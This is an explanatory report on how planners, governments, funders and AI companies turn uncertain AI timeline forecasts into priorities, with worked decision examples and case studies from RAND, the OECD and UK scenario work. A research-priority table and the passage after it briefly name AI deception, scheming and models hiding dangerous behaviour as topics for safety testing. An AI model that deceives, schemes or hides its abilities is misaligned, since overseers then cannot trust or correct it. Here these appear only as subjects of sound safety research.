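Raising every forecast by the same amount would be a mistake. The past errors amount to few independent tests, and they come mostly from subjects in which AI improved unusually fast. If forecasters have already adjusted for these errors, a planner who adds her own correction will correct for them twice. LEAP's panel has changed its forecasts of AI's overall impact only slightly, but other forecasters may have changed theirs more.

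Forecasts about other subjects may not need correcting. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions. Events generally happened about as often as forecasters expected, though the study found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Nardo's examples suggest that people who were right about AI's capabilities may have no special insight into how governments or the public will respond.

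A planner could instead work out what pace of progress a forecast implies and ask whether there is a good reason for it. If the 80% time horizon takes until 2030 to grow from 1.5 hours to eight, it doubles only every 18 to 23 months. If the experts expect a shortage of chips or electricity to slow progress that much, she can judge whether she agrees. If they give no reason, she should put more weight on the trend and bring the date forward, while keeping some probability on a plateau. The same check might lead her to lower a forecast for household robots if it implies that they will suddenly improve much faster than they have so far.

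## How can an uncertain forecast guide a choice of priorities?

After checking and adjusting a forecast, a planner still has to decide whether to change plans in response. Often no change is needed, because the plan that was best before is still best.

### When a forecast changes a decision

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects to prepare for a critical AI capability. A quick project, such as writing emergency guidance for hospitals, is worth 6 units of benefit whenever the capability arrives. A slow programme, such as training new specialists, is worth 10 units if the capability arrives after five years and nothing if it arrives sooner.

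If the chance of early arrival is p, the slow programme has an expected value of 10(1 − p). This equals the quick project's value of 6 when p is 40%, so the funder should choose the slow programme if p is below 40% and the quick project if p is above it.

If experts raise their estimate from 10% to 20%, the slow programme's expected value falls from 9 to 8, and the funder should still choose it. If they raise it from 35% to 45%, the value falls from 6.5 to 5.5, and the funder should switch to the quick project. A newspaper would probably give more attention to the first change, because the estimate has doubled.

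Forecasts of very advanced AI fall on both sides of 40%. LEAP's medians imply about 20% by 2039, while forecasts from the AI Futures Project give 35–65% before 2028, though for a different milestone. This funder would gain a lot from learning which group to trust, but nothing from learning that LEAP's 20% should have been 10%, since both are below 40%.

The 40% threshold depends only on the values of the two projects (1 − 6/10). If the slow programme were worth 8 units, the threshold would be 25%, and at 20 units it would be 70%. Funders may know even less about these values than about when the capability will arrive. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that two people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because they have different goals, budgets or attitudes to risk.

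The same example shows how much a better forecast is worth. At 40%, both options have an expected value of 6. If the funder knew the arrival date in advance, she would choose the quick project in the 40% of cases where the capability comes early and the slow programme in the other 60%. Her expected value would be 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4, so knowing the date would be worth 2.4 units. At 10%, it would be worth only 0.6 units, because she would choose the slow programme anyway in 90% of cases.

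Nobody can tell her the date, but she could commission a study. Suppose it is equally likely to lower her estimate from 40% to 35% or raise it to 45%. She would choose the slow programme at 35%, for 6.5 units, and the quick project at 45%, for 6. The average is 6.25, which is 0.25 units more than she would expect without the study, so the study is worth 0.25 units. If she starts at 15%, and the study will move her to either 5% or 25%, she will choose the slow programme whatever it finds. That study is worth nothing for this decision, even though it changes her estimate by twice as much.

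### Splitting the budget

Most funders can split their budget between projects, and the first grants in a field usually do more good than later ones. Suppose each project's value rises with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money produces half of the benefit. The funder should then divide the budget so that the last unit of money adds the same value to each project. This happens when each project's share is proportional to the square of its expected value. At a 20% chance of early arrival, the expected values are 8 and 6, so the projects should get 64% and 36% of the budget.

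| Chance of early arrival | Slow programme's expected value with the full budget | Best choice if she can fund only one | Slow programme's share of a split budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Slow | 69% |
| 20% | 8 | Slow | 64% |
| 35% | 6.5 | Slow | 54% |
| 45% | 5.5 | Quick | 46% |
| 70% | 3 | Quick | 20% |

With a split budget, there is no threshold at which the whole plan reverses. Raising the forecast from 35% to 45% moves only 8% of the money. A funder who plans for 35% when she should have planned for 45% loses half a unit if she has to choose one project, but about 0.03 units if she can split the budget. At 40%, splitting the budget also reduces the value of knowing the date from 2.4 units to 0.9.

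The philosopher Toby Ord argues for a mix of quick and slow work in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, counting the time to plan, write and publish it, and he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world before then. He used to think there wasn't enough time to write another book, but now thinks he gave this argument too much weight.

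Ord recommends that people plan for a wide range of dates, not just the most likely one. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave top-human-level AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. By that forecast, someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, had a 65% chance of being wrong.

He also thinks governments and universities should give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. In the funder's example, the quick project would then be worth more if the capability comes early. If it is worth 9 units in that case and still 6 otherwise, the probability of early arrival needed to justify choosing it falls from 40% to 31%.

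However, Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival, not just hedging against it. Slow projects can grow a great deal if there is time. Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009, has grown from a handful of people to more than 10,000 members. Projects meant to pay off in 2035 also shouldn't depend too much on today's companies and politicians, because others may have replaced them by then.

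### Planning without a probability

These calculations all need a probability, and the people making a decision may not agree on one. Robust decision making is a method that RAND researchers use in such cases. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and the main uncertainties.
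2. Analysts use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. They weigh the benefits of fixing those failures against the difficulty, then revise the options and test them again.

One example is a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan was to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the agency hadn't considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030, with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted the plan as failing if the combined cost of the plan and any water shortages was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

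The analysts then found that costs were high when three things happened together: there was at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeped into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan should do reasonably well.

The agency could prepare for that combination without knowing whether it would happen. The number of failures fell to about 30 if the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years for a growing gap between supply and demand and corrected it. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25. A more ambitious plan would have eliminated almost all of them but been harder to carry out.

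The original plan failed in 60% of the futures that the analysts examined. They didn't need to say how likely each future was, so these figures aren't probabilities.

The method can also show which assumptions a disagreement depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Analysts ran a model with thousands of combinations of values for 17 uncertain quantities and found that two quantities mattered most for whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards.

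The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. Almost any other assumption would have reversed their conclusion. From this result, as from the funder's 40%, people can see what they would have to believe to prefer one option over the other.

The funder could use the method without estimating the chance of early arrival. With the same diminishing returns as before, an equal split gives her about 4.2 units if the capability comes early and 11.3 if it comes late. With hindsight, the most she could have got is 6 units in the early case and 11.7 in the late case, so an equal split leaves her at most 1.8 units short. Putting everything into the quick project could leave her 5.7 units short, and putting everything into the slow programme could leave her 6 short.

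The second step is the hardest to apply to AI. The water agency had a model of how rain, demand and prices affect its costs, but no one has a comparably reliable model of how AI progress would affect a country. The analysts also have to judge which futures are plausible, even if they never write down a probability. If they include every disaster they can imagine, no affordable plan will pass, but plans won't be tested against any disaster they leave out.

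*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still presents the method as a way to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Some AI proposals use similar reasoning without the modelling. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down.

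### RAND's framework for AI policy

The 2026 RAND report by Sarma and colleagues sorts AI policies by how much they depend on timing. Robust options are worth having whether very advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these include technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination. AI companies can invest in safety research, and funders can invest in better measurement.

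Timeline-dependent options make sense only if AI develops within a certain period. Planners who impose strict safety requirements in the near future assume that it will arrive soon, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs assume that it won't. Sarma and colleagues don't rule out such options, but they want planners to state the assumption and check it regularly.

The researchers acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend as "robust" might not be ready in time if AI reaches human level between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should begin immediately, starting with whatever they can finish quickly.

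They also recommend different evidence for different kinds of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before its release. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments therefore need access to unreleased models and people who can test them. Governments should also ask whether a new ability helps attackers in practice, since someone with a design for a pathogen may still be unable to make it.

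Labour policy can respond to observed effects, such as job losses and changes in wages, because these usually build up over years. But a government can't create a retraining system or better unemployment insurance in the month people need them. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare the money, laws and staff in advance and use them when the effects appear. They acknowledge that these preparations could still fail if AI replaces many office workers at once, since there may be no new jobs to retrain them for.

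Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue steadily regardless of the latest forecast, because these investments take years to produce results and stopping and restarting them is expensive. That is a good reason not to cancel a doctoral programme whenever a survey's forecast shifts by a year or two, but it doesn't make the programme robust. Like the slow programme in the funder's example, training that takes eight years may be worth little if the critical capability arrives in five.

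The three kinds of policy also overlap. For instance, a new model that can find flaws in software may require security measures and change which research a government should fund.

### Reassessment triggers

Planners can make a slow programme less risky by deciding in advance when to review it. If the funder reviews the programme after two years and sees clear signs of early arrival, she can move the remaining money to quick work and get 4 units instead of nothing. If the review always catches early arrival and never gives a false alarm, the programme's expected value becomes 4p + 10(1 − p), where p is the chance of early arrival. The programme then beats the quick project as long as p is below 67%, compared with 40% without the review.

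A less reliable review helps less. If it misses half of the early arrivals, the threshold is 50%. If it catches them all but also leads her to abandon the programme in a fifth of the cases where the capability arrives late, the threshold is 58%. A trigger's value therefore depends on how early and reliably people can observe it, and on how much of the plan they can still change.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress. One is AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close, since models can already finish some week-long tasks. Outsiders can't easily check the second, because the AI companies have most of the data. Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure it in a standard way, but note that each may be reluctant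 to go first for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators.

But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that people expected to remain difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. It's hard to say in advance which result should count, experts will argue about its importance, and the right response will depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would rather use the indicators to organise regular discussion.

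One of their examples shows how quickly indicators go out of date. In early 2026 they listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level, but by September the best score was 94%. A government that had chosen FrontierMath as its only trigger would have had to act on a mathematics score, whether or not AI had become more dangerous.

A trigger that leads only to a meeting is easy to ignore, and the lack of a dramatic response to past milestones could also justify stronger commitments. An organisation could promise to hold a review within a month of a trigger and to adopt a default measure unless it publishes its reasons not to. This leaves room for judgement but requires the organisation to defend doing nothing. Reviews also need to be frequent, because yearly ones may be too slow if AI changes as quickly as some forecasters expect.

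### Forecasts of what would happen if

To judge whether she can prevent an epidemic, a health minister needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an epidemic if the law required a certain safeguard. A forecast that an epidemic has a 1% chance of happening isn't enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

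The experts also considered what would happen if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median forecast was then 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If these numbers are right, the two measures together would save at least 850 lives in 2028 on average (0.85% of 100,000), which a government could compare with their cost.

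Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A conditional forecast can still be useful when the forecast of the date is wrong. A planner who accepted the experts' median could have raised her estimate of the outbreak's probability from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as she saw the test result. It's less clear that experts revise their own forecasts this way. In a later survey of a different group, the median for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%.

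*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes that later survey, which tested how much one experiment would change forecasters' minds. The nonprofit Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. The novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

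The trial's result surprised most of the forecasters, but the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 30 didn't change their estimate. In a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. A government that would require DNA screening at any risk above 0.1% should do so after either result, so the trial wouldn't affect its decision.

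### Which questions are worth asking

Surveys like these are expensive, so it helps to know which questions will be informative. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to find them. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. The answers form a tree whose branches show how the estimate changes if each event happens.

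The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance. She thinks there's a 20% chance of a warning sign, which would raise her estimate to 30%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 5% if no warning sign appears, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

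The score uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a probability p, entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, the forecaster's entropy is 0.325 now. It would be 0.611 after a warning sign and 0.199 without one. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is 0.281, so she expects the answer to remove about 14% of her uncertainty.

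A question about a dramatic event can score much lower. If the warning sign would raise her estimate to 90% but had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the question would remove about 0.5% of her uncertainty, because she'd almost certainly learn only that the event hadn't happened.

On this measure, the interview questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites (p = 0.025). The most informative of all the interview questions asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale, followed by an ineffective response. Knowing the answer would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the most informative popular question, which asked whether OpenAI would say it had solved the main problems of controlling superhuman AI.

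The comparison relies on eight people's rough estimates of very unlikely events, so the ninefold figure is uncertain. The method also takes a lot of work, so for most uses McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, fewer questions and help from language models.

A question can also score highly without its answer helping anyone make a decision. The study that moved the funder from 15% to either 5% or 25% removed about 10% of her uncertainty but was worth nothing to her. The one that moved her from 40% to either 35% or 45% removed less than 1% but was worth a quarter of a unit. Planners should first work out at what probability their choice would change, then look for questions whose answers could move their forecast past it.

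### "If we act" and "if we see that someone acted"

Conditional forecasts can mislead people about the effects of a decision. For example, forecasters might consider an AI disaster more likely if a government restricts new models than if it doesn't, because governments tend to restrict models after something frightening has happened.

Suppose there's a 20% chance of a frightening incident. The risk of a disaster is 10% after such an incident and 1% otherwise, and restrictions would halve it in both cases. The government has a 90% chance of imposing restrictions after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise. Imposing restrictions in every case would reduce the overall risk to 1.4%, from 2.8% with no restrictions. But the probability of a disaster is 3.6% if we learn that the government imposed restrictions and 1.2% if we learn that it didn't, because restrictions are more likely after an incident.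 A careless reader would conclude from these two figures that restrictions triple the risk.

Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(disaster | restrictions) and the second as P(disaster | do(restrictions)). In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that the difference between them is a problem for proposals to base decisions on conditional betting markets. People might bet on a lower Tesla share price if the board fires Elon Musk, even when they think his successor would do better, because the board may fire him after the price has fallen. The economist Robin Hanson warned in 2013 that such markets can go wrong when decision-makers know something that traders don't.

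Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher market price and cancel bets on the other. A trader betting on heads should pay more for a bet on B, even though A is more likely to land heads, because if B always lands tails, other traders may find out and push its price down, so that her bet is cancelled and she gets her money back.

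Conditional trees have the same problem, because McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events in them to cause the outcome. On average, their experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems did something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why, since such an event might frighten governments into taking the risk seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in another study, a similar group expected more violent warnings to reduce the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

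One remedy is to hold the other circumstances fixed. In the example about restrictions, forecasters could estimate the risk with and without restrictions, first assuming a frightening incident and then assuming none. Both comparisons would show that restrictions halve the risk. Similarly, forecasters in the biosecurity study answered questions about safeguards on the assumption that AI had already reached a certain ability.

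Making a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances gets difficult when many circumstances matter. As Alexander notes, ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but feasible for AI systems. At least one company is trying something like this, though no one has published a study of how well it works. The method also requires someone to think of the variables that matter.

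### Is it better to prepare too much than too little?

When planners can't agree on how likely very advanced AI is to arrive early, some argue that they should prepare for it anyway, because being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon. As Sarma and colleagues explain the argument, if the technology arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators may have to improvise. If governments prepare and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have trained experts and built testing laboratories sooner than necessary, but both will still be useful.

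Critics reply that preparing also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present problems. Premature rules may favor large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open-source projects, and hold back AI tools that people need to defend themselves. Nobody can count the inventions lost this way. Taken far enough, the argument for preparing could also justify any amount of spending, because a bit more money might always prevent some further disaster.

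A planner can partly answer that last objection by judging each increase in spending separately. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units and has a 10% chance of happening. The first 5 units spent on preparation would lower the chance to 6%, which saves 40 units on average. Another 5 units would lower it to 5%, which saves 10. A third 5 units would lower it only to 4.8%, which saves 2. The planner should therefore spend only 10 units, even though the disaster would cost 1,000.

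But if the disaster would cost 100,000 units, the third 5 units would save 200 and seem well worth spending. This is the objectors' point, and it is hardest to answer when the possible loss is human extinction. Planners can still compare ways of reducing the risk and start by funding those that reduce it most per unit of money, but this comparison doesn't settle how much to spend in total. The calculation also depends on guesses about how much each measure helps, and people who want the money have an interest in guessing high.

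Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures that are useful on any timeline. They also accept the argument that acting too late is worse than acting too early, but mainly for security, where they think testing dangerous capabilities too late is much worse than testing them too early. The argument seems right for laboratories and expertise, but it is weaker for strict rules, which can do harm even if AI arrives early.

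Warning too loudly that AI will soon transform the world can also make later preparation harder. In Forethought's essay, Ord worries that if the transformation takes longer, people may dismiss those who warned about it, leaving them with less influence when it happens. This gives planners another reason to start with measures they can easily defend or reverse. If AI progress stalls, a government can give a testing laboratory other work, but repealing a premature law won't bring back small companies that closed because of it.

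## How do governments, AI companies and funders use these forecasts?

Many organisations cite AI forecasts, but few have published evidence that a forecast changed what they funded or built. Some ask experts to rank problems, some test their plans against several possible futures, and some choose a date and work towards it. AI companies also have safety rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability, whenever that happens.

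### Ranking by experts

In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, set up an expert group on the future of AI. The group aimed to help policymakers act early on possible future benefits and risks, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023).

The group started with a list of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. According to the OECD's (2024) summary of the group's second meeting, members began scoring all 131 items in August 2023, from 0 to 10 for "importance" and "actionability". Importance meant how much governments should focus on an item, given the size and likelihood of its possible effects. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. The instructions suggested thinking about the next 10 to 20 years, so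 this was not strictly a five-year exercise.

The OECD also calculated how much the members disagreed about each item. It then took the items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and scored in the top half of the actionability scale, and used them to describe futures that governments should want or avoid. In one of the good futures, someone controls the training and release of high-risk models. The group planned to work out at its next meeting which policies would lead towards the good futures.

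This procedure relies on forecasts but records them only as part of the importance score. Two members might both give a risk 8 out of 10, one because she thinks it is likely and fairly harmful, the other because he thinks it is unlikely but disastrous. The OECD's measure of disagreement would show no difference between them. Some members also pointed out that the survey covered how much AI would change things but included little about how fast, although governments can respond more easily to gradual change.

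The OECD did plan to ask for probabilities, but too late for them to influence its first ranking. By June 2024 it had settled on 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and had drafted a report on the ten most important of each, according to its summary of the group's fifth meeting (OECD, 2024). It had not yet begun the forecasting exercise, in which experts and superforecasters were going to estimate the probability of benefits and risks that the group had already identified.

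The OECD published the final report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, in November 2024. Its ten policy priorities include clear rules on who is liable for harm, bans on some uses of AI, and more money for safety research, according to the OECD's *AI's potential futures*. These documents don't show any government changing a law or a budget in response. The clearest effects were inside the OECD, where the scores shaped the scenario exercise and the group's later discussions.

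The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked more narrowly which technical research on AI safety and security would reduce severe risks most for a given amount of money. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 specialists rated some of 105 research areas (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*).

The specialists rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The "importance" statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The "tractability" statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

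| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
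| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

Research on forecasting ranked first, but only three people rated its importance, and all of them strongly agreed that it mattered. If one had merely agreed, the area would have ranked third, and if one had been neutral, it would have ranked sixth. The results for monitoring agents, which nine people rated, and for detecting hidden abilities, which ranked sixth with 16 raters, are more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues treat the ranking as a rough guide.

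They also meant to list only areas that scored at least 4 on both scales, but two of their top 15 scored lower on tractability. These were the safety of interactions among many AI agents (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.50). They also dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings for either importance or tractability. This method will tend to leave out fields that hardly anyone studies, which may be what a funder is looking for.

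Multiplying scores for agreement is crude, but numbering the scale from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would leave the order of the top 15 almost unchanged. The amount of money and time in the question matters far more. Strengthening controls on who can access AI systems scored 4.75 for importance, higher than 12 of the top 15, but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise score was about 13. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for security work of this kind, and the same specialists might have ranked these controls near the top if the question had offered $200 million over five years.

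The survey had no question about when dangerous AI would arrive, but its two-year limit favors quick projects, as a forecast of early arrival would. A project that needs four years to show results gets a low score for tractability whether the danger comes in 2028 or 2045.

There is also no evidence that the ranking changed any grants. O'Brien and colleagues mention that the foundation Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas, including tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. But the foundation's call for proposals closed in April 2025, a month before the survey came out.

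Other rankings use explicit probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks up to late 2030. Assuming governments and organisations carry on as they are, the experts on average put the probability of a catastrophe at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races between developers or countries. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

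Taking these figures literally would be unwise. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower. But LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI disaster by 2031 at only about 16%, even though their survey set a much lower threshold for deaths. The Delphi study's figures may be higher partly because it counted intangible harms and reported averages instead of medians. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference line for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

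The comparison between risks is more useful, though how useful depends on what a funder wants to know. Competitive races were among the most severe risks without new precautions, but with precautions the probability of a catastrophe fell to 10% or less. Environmental harm wasn't among the five most severe risks, but its probability of causing a catastrophe stayed above 10% even with precautions. The severity ranking alone doesn't show how much precautions help or what they cost, and a funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible needs to know both.

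The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for acting to the companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, but the paper doesn't report any change to the bank's plans or anyone else's.

### Testing plans against scenarios

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science, which gives ministers and officials scientific advice, developed five scenarios for AI in 2030 with help from more than 70 experts. It began with five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and how widely people would use it, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Staff removed the ones that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

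Much of this was soon out of date, and the Government Office for Science replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June 2026, 14 months after publishing the first. The new version treats the effect of AI on jobs as a separate, sixth uncertainty, because people may use AI a great deal without losing work to it. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and a high score for security means that AI is safer.

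| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Officials test a policy by noting where it would fail in each scenario, who would lose from it, and which changes would help in more than one future. The scenarios leave out UK government action so officials can add their own policy and see what difference it makes. The office also suggests testing plans against shocks. For example, if a plan assumes that companies and governments can check whether a new model is safe, officials should ask what would happen if general-purpose AI had too many uses for anyone to check.

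The office didn't estimate how likely each scenario is, but it published some expectations that fit some scenarios better than others. For instance, it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at that level.

The Department of Health and Social Care used the scenarios to test its strategies. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the UK would use and govern advanced AI. It kept only three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Staff then considered the effects on patients, workers, hospitals and social care, and revised the scenarios after interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry.

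By dropping the two slower scenarios, the department in effect forecast that they were unlikely, although it gave no probability. If its workforce plan assumed, for example, that AI would do a fifth of doctors' paperwork by 2030, the plan might work in all three remaining scenarios but leave hospitals short of staff if progress slowed.

The three scenarios also score 4 or 5 for adoption. The department did consider how deeply the health system would adopt AI, but none of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios combines very capable AI with little use of it. The office acknowledges that this combination could occur if laws, costs or habits limit adoption. The UK's experience with AI in radiology suggests that a health department should take that possibility seriously.

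The office says departments across government have used its scenarios, though it describes only the health department's work in detail. It explains how staff there adapted and checked the scenarios, but doesn't name a policy or budget that changed as a result.

The OECD has also moved from ranking to scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possible futures, in which AI progress either stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends, using information up to October 2025. They scored AI in each future on nine kinds of ability, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects. They gave no probabilities and concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four.

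In the OECD's slow scenario for 2030, AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. In its scenario where progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. The British scenarios describe similar levels. AI can already finish some software tasks that take people a week, so in software it has roughly reached the level that both slow scenarios describe for 2030. AI is much less reliable at other kinds of work, and progress could still stall. But a department that wants to test its plans against a slowdown should now assume that the slowdown starts from a higher level of capability.

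Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, and Francesca Rossi, who co-chairs the OECD's expert group, both advised on the British scenarios. The similarity between the two sets therefore isn't independent evidence that they cover the right futures.

The OECD paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. This doesn't show that a government changed its plans.

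### Planning around a date or a trend

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for several futures, but some organisations choose a date or assume that a trend will continue. Changes in what organisations do are easiest to see in these cases.

The UK's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, says developers trained leading models in 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2019, and expects similar growth by 2029. If progress continues at that rate, the plan expects AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by then.

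One of its recommendations was to expand the computing power available to public researchers at least 20-fold by 2030. The government accepted this, and in June 2025 it promised an extra £1 billion to pay for it.

The forecast is a reason for a large expansion, but not for 20-fold in particular. If leading models do use 10,000 times as much computing power by 2029, a public system that grows 20-fold will fall behind them by a factor of 500. The 10,000-fold assumption is also high, since growth rates since 2010 would give about 1,000- to 7,800-fold over five years. But even if growth were only 1,000-fold, public researchers would need much more than a 20-fold increase to keep up, so the target presumably reflects what the government could afford and what researchers would do with the machines.

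OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Sam Altman described these as internal goals and said the company might fail to meet them. The later date was less than two and a half years away, so the plan covers a shorter period than most of the forecasts in this report.

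On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the company defines a research intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined the goal, built the system and judged the result itself, so its claim is weaker evidence than a forecast that outsiders can judge.

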